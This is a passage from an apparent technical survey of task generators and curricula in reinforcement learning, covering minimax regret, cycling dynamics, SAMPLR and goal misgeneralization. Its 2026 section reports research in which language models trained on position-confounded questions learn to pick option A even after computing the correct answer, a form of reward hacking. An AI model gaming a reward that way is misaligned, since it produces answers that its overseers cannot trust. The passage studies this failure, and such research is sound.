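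Experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time afterward on judgments they were confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77% on the final 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

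With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models means little, but the gap between Fable 5 and the experts is larger than that. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the experts could discuss a proposal and change their minds, while the models judged without discussion. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted it. This could matter for a task generator, since a proposal can follow the prompt closely and still be a poor use of the learner's time.

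*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested what models propose rather than what they prefer. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers the same communities published in 2026. The models found the problems and general methods that people were working on but rarely the specific approaches. This alone wouldn't show poor taste, since the models' approaches might have been better. But experts who didn't know who had written each proposal rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, especially on the chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared received the lowest ratings.

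A smaller study, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), gave models 80 choices between possible next steps for 19 machine-learning papers to see how their preferences differed from the human authors' choices, which it did not assume were correct. Where models consistently disagreed with the authors, they often preferred to scale up or generalize the existing result. A task generator with the same preference might favor larger or broader versions of known tasks over different kinds of tasks.

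The strongest support for using model judgment in task generation is still that learners did better with it, as in Crafter and in the Craftax experiments by Pappalardo and colleagues. In both cases, the model judged only whether one task repeats another or whether one skill helps with another, in a game that people have described at length. TASTE requires an overall verdict on something new, and models do much worse at that. A generator that keeps inventing tasks will increasingly need this kind of verdict, while one that works through a well-documented game can rely mostly on the narrower judgments.

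### What generator and learner optimize

OMNI's generator ranks tasks by learning progress, multiplied by 1 if the language model labels the task interesting and by 0.001 if it labels the task boring. If the labels never changed, the sum of signed progress would again equal final performance minus initial performance, with each task weighted by its multiplier. The language model would then set the task weights, which the designer chooses in methods based on progress alone.

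The labels change because they depend on what the learner can do. Suppose its success rate at collecting two pieces of wood rises from 0 to 0.4 while the task counts as interesting. The learner then gets better at collecting one piece, the label for two pieces changes to boring, and the success rate for two pieces rises to 1. The weighted progress is 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.4006. If the label had stayed the same, the total would have been 1. The total therefore depends on the order in which the learner acquires skills as well as on the skills it ends up with. The boring label also weakens the protection against forgetting. If the success rate on a boring task falls, OMNI multiplies that change by 0.001, so the task gets hardly any extra practice and the learner may lose the skill unless related tasks maintain it.

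In OMNI-EPIC, language models propose and approve the tasks and write the reward that the learner maximizes. The generator has no numerical score. Its closest equivalent to an objective is the request in the prompt for learnable and interesting tasks, as a particular model interprets it. Changing the prompt or the model changes the objective, even if the rest of the program stays the same. Unlike minimax regret, OMNI-EPIC has no proof of what the learner would achieve at equilibrium, because it doesn't define a game with payoffs.

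So far, these systems have optimized only weakly for the model's approval. OMNI only asks the model to label tasks on a fixed list, and OMNI-EPIC discards a rejected task and asks for another. Neither trains the generator to win approval. Zhang and colleagues expect that such training would eventually produce tasks that the model rates as interesting but people don't, in line with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. They propose collecting human ratings and retraining the judge on them as often as necessary. The generator would then follow the raters' taste more closely, and someone would have to choose the raters.

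## Whether generator and learner maximize one quantity

A generator and a learner each optimize their own score. Whether together they also increase a single quantity depends mostly on how the generator's score changes when the learner gets better at a task.

### Shared and opposed interests

Game theory has an exact version of the question, which is whether the players are in a potential game. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its strategy, a single function shared by all the players changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Many games have no such function. Where one exists, players who all improve their own payoffs in small steps also increase the shared function, as Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*.

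| Generator's score | Effect on the score when the learner improves at a task | What the pair maximizes together |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (random drawing) | None | Average return |
| Negative return, or regret | Falls | Nothing, in general |
| Learnability | Rises below 50% success, falls above | Nothing, in general |
| Signed learning progress | Rises | Roughly, final weighted performance |
| Novelty of the task alone | None | Nothing, in general |

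In Jiang and colleagues' formal game, a random generator's payoff is constant, whatever the learner does. Only the learner adapts, and it maximizes its average return over the distribution the programmer chose. The constant payoff does not explain why that distribution is uniform, since any other would give the generator the same payoff.

Regret is the best possible return on a task minus the learner's return. The best possible return doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so when the learner improves on a given task, the regret that the generator maximizes falls by exactly as much as the learner's return rises.

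With learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, the generator's and learner's objectives align only while p is below 50%. The slope is 1 − 2p, so a small improvement from 20% raises the generator's score, while a small improvement from 80% lowers it.

Of these objectives, learning progress comes closest to matching the learner's. Signed progress adds up to final performance minus initial performance, so a generator that maximized the total would score higher whenever the learner ended up better at a task with positive weight. The two objectives still differ, because the learner's updates optimize only the current task and can worsen performance on other tasks included in the generator's total. Absolute progress adds another conflict because it also rewards forgetting.

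A generator that scores only the novelty of a task gets the same score whether the learner solves the task or fails it. It tries to cover the possible tasks evenly, while the learner maximizes return on the tasks it is given. The next task may well lower that return, because a new kind of task is often harder. POET's limits on difficulty and Enhanced POET's rankings of agents make the generator depend partly on the learner's results.

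### A pair that goes in circles

The two T-shaped mazes, which look identical but need opposite turns, show what can happen when interests conflict. As before, q is the learner's probability of turning left, and its regret is 2 − 2q in the left-hand maze and 2q in the right-hand one. If g is the generator's probability of choosing the left-hand maze, the average regret is

g(2 − 2q) + (1 − g)2q = 1 − 4(q − ½)(g − ½)

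Suppose that each side repeatedly takes a tiny step in the direction that helps it most, with the learner lowering this number and the generator raising it. The slopes give the rates of change:

rate of change of q = 4(g − ½)

rate of change of g = −4(q − ½)

The learner turns left more often while left-hand mazes are common, and the generator moves away from left-hand mazes while the learner favors left turns. Starting with q at 0.5 and g at 0.8, the pair goes through these states:

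| Part of the cycle completed | q | g | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3/8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5/8 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| 3/4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 7/8 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Full cycle | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

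The cycle ends with the same q and g it started with, so any fixed function of q and g also ends at its starting value. No such function can therefore rise throughout the cycle, whether it measures return, regret, difficulty or anything else.

The learner starts with the minimax regret policy, which is to turn left half the time. Training moves it away from that policy because left-hand mazes are common at that point, so turning left earns more reward.

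Letcher and colleagues analyze the same structure in a game where one player minimizes xy and the other minimizes −xy. The players' distance from the equilibrium stays constant, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. Opposed interests do not always have this effect. If one player chooses x to minimize x² + y² and the other chooses y to maximize it, the game has a potential function, because neither player's best move depends on the other's. A learner and its tasks are rarely independent in this way.

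The problem remains with neural networks. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which each player adjusts the parameters of a smooth function whose output sets the player's probabilities. They proved that in games with two options per player and an equilibrium that mixes them, the parameters also travel in closed loops if the starting point allows the players to reach the equilibrium probabilities. From other starting points, training can get stuck at settings that are not equilibria of the underlying game.

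Real training takes finite steps, which can turn the cycle into an outward spiral. If each step moves q by a tenth of g's distance from ½, and g by a tenth of q's, the path's distance from the center grows by about 37% per lap. A path that starts 0.3 from the center therefore brings one of the probabilities to 0 or 1 during the second lap. Flokas and colleagues proved that players taking finite steps in a related class of games also can't approach the equilibrium. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, the path cycles again.

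*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) blended a game of shared interests with one of opposed interests, and the cycling broke down as the shared part grew.

### What shared interests would do

Suppose the generator in the T-mazes instead helped the learner by lowering average regret. From the same starting point, the generator's probability of choosing the left-hand maze and the learner's probability of turning left would both rise to 1. Average regret would fall from 1 to 0 without ever rising, so the two would optimize one quantity, but the learner would fail every right-hand maze.

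A progress-based generator with fixed, equal weights on both mazes could not succeed this way. The learner's return is 2q − 1 in one maze and 1 − 2q in the other. These average to 0 at every value of q, so training on either maze produces no total progress. The designer's choice of quantity therefore matters at least as much as whether the generator and learner maximize the same one.

### Saddle points and equilibrium theorems

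With both probabilities at ½, average regret is 1, and neither side can change it alone. If both probabilities move the same way, regret falls, and if they move in opposite ways, it rises. This is a saddle point. In general, for a function f that the learner minimizes and the generator maximizes, (q\*, g\*) is a saddle point if

f(q\*, g) ≤ f(q\*, g\*) ≤ f(q, g\*) for every q and g

At a maximum, the two sides cannot increase the quantity by moving alone or together. At a saddle point, neither side can improve its result by moving alone, but a joint move may still increase the quantity. The saddle point is an equilibrium in both versions of the T-maze game. The helpful pair leaves it after the smallest disturbance, while the opposed pair circles it.

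The difference also affects how researchers can monitor training. When a system maximizes one quantity, a rise in that quantity is evidence of progress. Letcher and colleagues point out that when several objectives compete, there may be no such measure. A drop in the generator's regret score might mean that the learner has improved, or only that the generator is temporarily choosing the wrong tasks.

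John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a saddle point if the players can randomize. In 1958, Maurice Sion extended this to functions that are convex (bowl-shaped) in the minimizing player's choice and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximizing player's. The proof that PAIRED's learner has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium relies on a theorem of this kind.

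*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* objects that the PAIRED proof treats the learner as choosing from a finite list of policies. In practice, the learner and PAIRED's generator both adjust the parameters of neural networks. Average regret is not convex in the learner's parameters or concave in the generator's, so a saddle point in those parameters may not exist.

Even if one exists, finding it can be very hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, considered programs that can look up a function's value and slope at any point. The programs only had to find a point where no small move improves either side's result at a rate above ε. When a program minimizes a single smooth function, it can reach the equivalent target in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ε². With two opposed players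 and no restriction on the function's shape, some cases require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with unlimited computing time between queries. This result concerns the hardest cases, so particular generators and learners may do much better.

Less is known about learnability and other scores that give the generator and learner partly shared interests. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games, the long-run behavior of any learning rule must differ from the set of equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds that this result depends on a strict definition of convergence. A rule that computes an equilibrium in advance and then moves straight toward it would always reach it. But no known rule has steps that are practical to compute and is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game.

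### Keeping old policies

Over a full cycle, q averages ½, which is the minimax regret policy. Flokas and colleagues proved that the averages over time also approach the equilibrium values in their two-option games. A designer could therefore keep many policies from a run and choose among them at random, instead of using only the last.

Sygkounas and colleagues do something similar in COvolve. Their program stores every policy and task, measures each policy's success on each task, and calculates the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result. The latest policy alone often did worse on earlier tasks, while the mixture kept its performance. In a simulated town not used in training, the mixture averaged 0.71 out of 1, the latest policy 0.62, and an equal mixture of all policies 0.13. These averages come from only two runs.

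At any one moment, COvolve has a single objective, the best worst-case result over the stored tasks. Adding a policy cannot lower this value, because the policy need not be used, and adding a task cannot raise it. COvolve keeps adding both, so the value can rise or fall over time.

### The worst case as the learner's objective

Someone who thinks the pair does optimize one quantity could answer that the cycling example looks at the wrong one. The right one would be the policy's worst-case regret, which doesn't depend on the generator's current choice. In the T-mazes this is

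Φ(q) = max(2q, 2 − 2q) = 1 + 2|q − ½|

The minimax regret policy minimizes Φ by definition, so this correctly describes the learner at equilibrium. But it does not correctly predict training in the table above, where worst-case regret rises from 1.00 to 1.60 during the first quarter of the cycle.

It succeeds if the generator is much faster than the learner. Suppose q is 0.8 and the generator immediately switches to the right-hand maze, where regret is 1.6. The learner then turns left less and less often, and worst-case regret falls until q reaches ½. If q drops below ½, the generator switches mazes, which pushes q back up.

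*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves a version of this idea for functions that are concave in the fast player's choice. If the slow player takes much smaller steps, it will find a point where Φ is nearly flat, even if the fast player lags somewhat behind its best response. With equal step sizes, the same method can cycle or diverge.

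Φ is still the learner's objective alone. When the generator plays its best response, its payoff equals Φ, so successful training lowers the quantity that the generator maximizes.

### A convergence proof for generators

*An Optimisation Framework* applies this theorem to task selection. Its generator is a list of probabilities, one for each task in a fixed set, instead of a neural network. If yᵢ is the probability of task i and sᵢ the learner's regret on it, the generator maximizes

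Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ + αH(y), where H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

H is the entropy, which is highest when all tasks are equally likely, and α sets how much it counts. Without this term, the generator's best response would usually be to choose one task every time. The term makes each task's probability in the best response proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), apart from a small minimum that the method gives every task. In the T-mazes with q at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the generator would choose the left-hand maze 31% of the time instead of never.

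The entropy term also stops the cycling. It pulls g toward ½, so the pair spirals inward even if both sides move at the same speed. The pair's distance from the equilibrium now falls throughout, although neither side's payoff measures it.

The learner's objective changes slightly too. If we ignore the minimum probabilities, Φ becomes α log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/α), which exceeds the largest regret by at most α log N for N tasks. With 1,000 tasks and α at 0.01, the difference is at most 0.07. A larger α makes the generator's response smoother but moves the learner's objective further from worst-case regret. It also gives more practice to tasks with lower regret, which should reduce regret stagnation. With α at 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 gets 37% as much practice as a T-maze with a regret of 1.

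The proof requires the following conditions:

- The set of tasks is finite and doesn't change, attempts have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The learner's policy changes smoothly with its parameters and always leaves every action some minimum probability.
- The generator's learning rate is much higher than the learner's.
- The generator's score is regret or negative return, so that the game is zero-sum.

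Under these conditions, for any chosen ε, training eventually produces at least one policy where the slope of Φ is below ε. The number of updates needed grows with 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, so halving ε can require 16 times as many. That policy may not be the last one trained. A small slope also doesn't guarantee that Φ is at its minimum, so the learner could stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies. This guarantee is weaker than PAIRED's minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium, but it includes a proof that training reaches a policy that satisfies it.

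In their experiments, Monette and colleagues dropped some of these conditions because performance was better without them. They usually let new high-scoring tasks replace low-scoring ones, and they used a standard learning algorithm that the proof doesn't cover. They also tried learnability as the score, but the game is then no longer zero-sum.

Each method was run ten times. In grid mazes, where true regret can be calculated, the version of the method that used it as the score did far better than any other method on the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, agents trained with the method solved considerably more tasks than those trained with earlier methods, but only when the score was learnability. In Craftax, the method beat PLR using a version of learnability that also works for rewards other than success or failure. Sampling for Learnability did about as well with the same score,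 so the gain in Craftax probably came more from the score than from how the generator learned. The theorem allows the score used in the mazes, but not the scores used in the other two environments.

Whether Φ describes a system therefore depends partly on how quickly its generator responds. PAIRED's generator network adapts slowly, so Φ is an unreliable description during training, while curators such as PLR come closer to the fast generator in the theorem. But these curators use estimated regret, so even an ideally fast one would push the learner to do well on the tasks its estimates happen to favor.

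## How the choice of tasks changes what the learner pursues

A generator usually doesn't change the learner's reward function, but it can change what the learner comes to do, because training rewards a policy only for its results on the training tasks. If some events are more common in training than in use, the learner acts as if those events were more likely than they are. If two goals earn the same reward on nearly every training task, the learner may learn to pursue the wrong one.

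### Learning the wrong odds

Suppose a prize is behind door A or door B, and the learner must choose a door without knowing which one hides it. The reward for a correct choice is 1 at A and 2 at B. After deployment, the prize is behind A 90% of the time, but during training the generator puts it behind each door equally often.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in use |
|---|---|---|
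| Always pick A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always pick B | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In use, the learner picks B and earns 0.2, when it could have earned 0.9. Its training worked, because B was the better choice in the world it trained in. B earns more on average whenever the prize is at A less than two thirds of the time, so a generator can cause this mistake without showing both doors equally.

A generator that maximizes regret does only a little better. If the learner picks A with probability a, its regret is 1 − a when the prize is at A and 2a when it is at B. Its worst-case regret is lowest when a is one third. This minimax regret policy earns an average of 0.43 in use, less than half of what the learner would get by always picking A. The minimax regret rule ignores how likely the prize is to be at each location, which is reasonable when those probabilities are unknown but wastes useful information when they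 are known.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. They show that the altered odds matter only for facts the learner can't work out from what it has observed. If a label showed where the prize was, the learner could pick the right door under any mix of tasks, as long as both cases came up in training. Their main example is a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to see. A generator that favors icy roads because they are difficult could train the car to drive slowly even in fair weather.

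### Correcting the odds

The simplest correction is to stop the generator from controlling the hidden facts. The generator still chooses the road, but the program places ice at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The learner learns the correct odds of ice but rarely practices on it.

Their own method, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, lets the curator keep choosing icy roads and corrects the odds in each policy update. It adds a second simulator to robust PLR. At every time step of a replayed task:

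1. The second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first, including the car's position and speed.
2. It redraws the ice on all the road the car has yet to reach, using the real probabilities given what has happened so far.
3. It runs the learner's action, and the policy update uses the resulting reward and next state.

In the driving experiment, the rate of ice on the track varies from day to day and averages about 6%. If 5 of the first 10 stretches of road were icy, the correct estimate for the rest rises to 23%. The second simulator therefore redraws the remaining road with about that much ice, even if the curator picked a track that was half ice. In the door example, however often the curator put the prize at B, the program would move it to A 90% of the time before giving the reward, so the learner would learn to pick A.

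Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium, the policy is close to optimal under the true probabilities in the situations that arise on every task, including rare tasks. Training on randomly drawn tasks guarantees only that the policy does well on average.

### Fruit and black ice

In one experiment similar to the doors example, the learner crossed up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then chose an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time, with a reward of 3, and the banana was correct the other 30%, with a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gave an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

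Random sampling drew the fruit at its real frequency but reached an average return of only about 1.0, because the long levels were too hard to learn without a curriculum. Robust PLR did even worse because its curator kept switching which fruit was usually correct, so the learner never settled on one. When the fruit was drawn at its real frequency and the curator chose the number of rooms, the learner solved longer levels and chose the banana. SAMPLR and naive grounding are equivalent here, since the hidden fact affects only the last step.

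They differ in the driving experiment because ice affects the whole drive. The table gives average returns over ten runs on the Formula One tracks. In the table, PLR means robust PLR without a correction.

| Ice on the track | Random sampling | PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
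| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in realistic conditions and did significantly better than every other method at 40% ice and above. PLR came last in every condition because it showed drivers less ice than random sampling did, not because it made them too cautious. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so drivers have more to lose there and the regret estimates are larger. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a designer could easily guess it wrong.

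SAMPLR needs the real probabilities and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. Jiang and colleagues gave it a perfect model of both. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so SAMPLR gives up that advantage. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies curricula in which unobserved factors can make the best decisions in a practice task differ from those in the target task. Its algorithm requires less than SAMPLR, using only qualitative knowledge of what causes what to select practice tasks that avoid this problem.

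### When a cue stands in for the goal

A learner can also go wrong when nothing is hidden. In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is at the far end of every training level, the agent learns to run to the end and keeps doing so when the coin is somewhere else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues described such cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable in a new setting but acts as if it had a different reward, and so gets little of the real one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't set a threshold for "little".

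Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the definition more precise to ask which training objectives allow the failure. In their main example, a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Mazes with the cheese in that corner give no evidence about whether the right goal is the cheese or the corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for reaching the corner earns a return that is below the best possible by more than a chosen amount.

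Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, this mouse is an acceptable result. If the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse could get nothing. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not which of the acceptable policies a neural network will tend to learn.

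Random sampling also gives the learner few chances to correct the mistake. If one maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, a batch of 256 random mazes contains none of them about 77% of the time. When one turns up, it is a small part of the update, and the next batch probably has none.

A generator that maximizes regret handles rare tasks differently because its objective is a maximum, not an average. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in a distinguishing maze, however rare such mazes are, so the generator should find them and keep using them until the mouse goes to the cheese. A policy close to minimax regret does well on any mix of tasks if the learner can see which task it is in, as the mouse can. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy within ε of the best average return on every mix must be within ε of minimax regret. Any method that fully prevents the failure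 must therefore produce a policy close to minimax regret, whatever its generator optimizes.

Showing rare tasks far more often than they occur misled the learner at the doors, but it does no harm here, because the mouse can see where the cheese is and doesn't have to guess.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds.

| World | Source of reward | Misleading cue | Distinguishing mazes |
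|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese | The top-left corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese | A dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests |

They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and trained learners with random sampling, robust PLR and ACCEL. The two curators used either of two regret estimates. One, similar to MaxMC, used the learner's best past return in each maze. The other used an oracle that solved each maze to find the best possible return. Training took 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and each test used 256 distinguishing mazes.

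With random sampling, learners followed the cue unless at least about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Learners that followed the cue did well in ordinary mazes. In distinguishing mazes they still acted competently, reliably reaching the corner or the dish, or collecting more keys than they could use.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced learners that went to the cheese when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle did so in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Records of the training mazes support the explanation, because in nearly all cases the curators chose distinguishing mazes much more often than random sampling would have.

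Longer training with random sampling was a poor substitute for selecting mazes by regret. In Cheese on a Dish, when 1 maze in 1,000 was distinguishing, the learner trained with random sampling gradually stopped relying on the cue. When distinguishing mazes were rarer, random sampling still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The strength of the cue mattered too. In the main experiments, the learner's input made the dish more prominent by encoding its position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input encoded each position once, even random sampling was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies made random sampling much worse but hardly changed the results of the regret-based methods. The 10% and 1% thresholds are therefore specific to these worlds. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2%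 of training levels was enough.

### Where regret-based training failed

The worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the estimate based on past returns. A mouse seldom gets a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so the best return it had achieved was well below what was possible. The estimate was then too low in the mazes that mattered, and ACCEL filled its store with edited copies of other mazes. ACCEL did not have this problem when it used the oracle.

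Curators also depend on their supply of tasks. As distinguishing mazes became rarer, every curator except ACCEL with the oracle reached a point where its learners followed the cue again. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese, so they could make more distinguishing mazes from existing ones but not from ordinary mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure even though none of the original training mazes were distinguishing.

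Some learners that did well on average still missed the cheese in particular positions. All the experiments also used a reward that was correct in the rare mazes. Designers may not think about rare cases when they write a reward. If the reward is wrong in those cases, a generator that selects for them will train the learner thoroughly on the error.

If no distinguishing task is available before the learner is in use, no choice of training tasks can help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues instead let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when its surroundings look unfamiliar.

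### Work in 2026

The effect also appears in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 math word problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained models on two versions, one with the options shuffled and one in which the correct answer was always option A. Both versions used the same reward rule, which never rewarded a wrong answer.

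On new questions with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% after the shuffled training. After training on the version with the shortcut, it scored 26% and picked A 99% of the time. The larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly ignored the shortcut. Some models worked out the right number but picked A anyway.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions. Several recovered on math, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still picked A on about 84% of questions in a small test of other subjects. Adding distinguishing tasks late may therefore not have the same effect as including them from the start. The experiment shows what task selection can do, but the researchers chose the tasks by hand, so it doesn't show which tasks a generator would select.

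In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that order also matters in simple mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and color, then trained most of them on a second object. When an agent later faced two objects at once, its choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted its preference in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape influenced these choices more than color. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and if the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's new feature.

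This could be a problem for regret-based generators, whose objective favors distinguishing tasks only once the learner is following the cue. By then the cue may be hard to unlearn completely. Results from the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that enough practice can overcome this difficulty, but Brown and Young didn't test generators.

*SPADE* (2026) applies regret to language-model training. A language model designs environments and writes a hint for each one. The designer's reward is the solver's return with the hint minus the solver's return without it. If a solver followed a misleading cue and the hint named the real goal, this difference could be large, and the designer would be rewarded for making more such environments. If the solver ignored the hint, the difference would be zero, as it would be for an unsolvable environment. No published experiment seems to have tested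 this with a deliberately misleading cue.

### Predictions for the other objectives

The same reasoning can be applied to the other generators. Suppose a mouse has mastered the ordinary mazes and always goes to the corner.

| Generator's score | Score of a solvable distinguishing maze | Experiments with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (random drawing) | Same as any other maze | Fails if such mazes are rare |
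| Negative return | Highest, tied with unsolvable mazes | Fails |
| Regret | High | Works if the estimate and the supply of mazes are good enough |
| Learnability | 0 until the first success | None known |
| Learning progress | 0 unless the success rate is changing | None known |
| Novelty | Depends on the description | None known |
| Judged interestingness | Depends on the model and the prompt | None known |

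Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested return minimization. In Cheese in the Corner, with most training mixes, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn ordinary mazes. The learners didn't become competent even in ordinary mazes. The rest of this section is prediction.

**Learnability** should help once the mouse occasionally solves the distinguishing maze by luck. If it solves that maze one time in ten, the maze scores 0.09, while the mazes it has mastered score 0, so the distinguishing maze would rank first.

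Whether **learning progress** favors the distinguishing mazes depends on timing. Early in training, the mouse may sometimes find cheese away from the corner, then stop doing so as the habit of going to the corner takes over. A program that scores absolute progress would count this drop and send the mouse back to those mazes, while one that counts only gains would not. Once the habit is complete, success rates stop changing and both scores are 0. The result also depends on how the program divides mazes into tasks. If "find the cheese" is one task and 1% of its mazes are distinguishing, learning the right goal raises the success rate from 99% to 100%, which is about the size of the sampling error with 100 attempts.

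**Novelty** doesn't depend on whether the mouse fails. If the description includes the cheese's position, covering all 169 squares of the maze evenly would put the cheese in the corner less than 1% of the time, and the cue would stop working. If the description lists only the walls, novelty wouldn't push the generator to move the cheese. But covering the possibilities evenly is risky when the learner can't see the relevant fact. With the two doors, it produces the equal mix that taught the learner to pick B.

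**Judged interestingness** could either suppress distinguishing mazes or supply them. A model told that "the learner can find the cheese" may classify a maze with the cheese moved as a near-copy, and OMNI would then cut that maze's weight to a thousandth. But a model told that the cheese has always been in the corner might propose moving it, as a person would, and so supply a distinguishing maze where a curator has none to select. An experiment could test this by giving the model the training mazes and success rates and counting how often it proposes moving the cheese.

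## Whether the result is a goal

The mouse learned to run to the corner of its maze, although its designer wanted it to find the cheese and the generator may have been ranking mazes by regret. "The goal of this training" could therefore mean the goal of the designer, the generator, the learner, or the generator and learner together.

The designer clearly has goals. The other three are harder to judge, because researchers disagree about what a goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing a goal to a system.

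### Goals that help to predict behavior

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when this helps predict its behavior. Most people predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, because they couldn't trace its calculations. Similarly, knowing only that PAIRED's generator earns reward for regret, we can predict that it will learn not to seal off the exit. Attributing a goal is less useful for a curator such as PLR, whose ranking rule is short enough to read.

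MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They take a candidate goal and work out how a system would act if it pursued that goal with more or less skill. They then find the level of skill that best fits the system's actual choices and compare the fit with that of random choice:

goal-directedness = (average log-probability of the choices if the system pursues the goal) − (average log-probability if it chooses at random)

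Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. Random choice gives each move a log-probability of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it always went toward the cheese and 0 if it moved at random. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure treats avoidance the same as pursuit.

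PLR's replay probabilities happen to have exactly the form that this measure assigns to an agent imperfectly pursuing a goal. Here the goal is to practice highly ranked tasks, with the task at rank r worth −ln r. Suppose there are three stored tasks and we ignore the staleness term. When β is 1, the top task gets 55% of the replays and PLR scores 0.10. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the top task's share to 89% and the score to 0.69. A curator that always replayed the top task would score 1.10, the maximum for three options.

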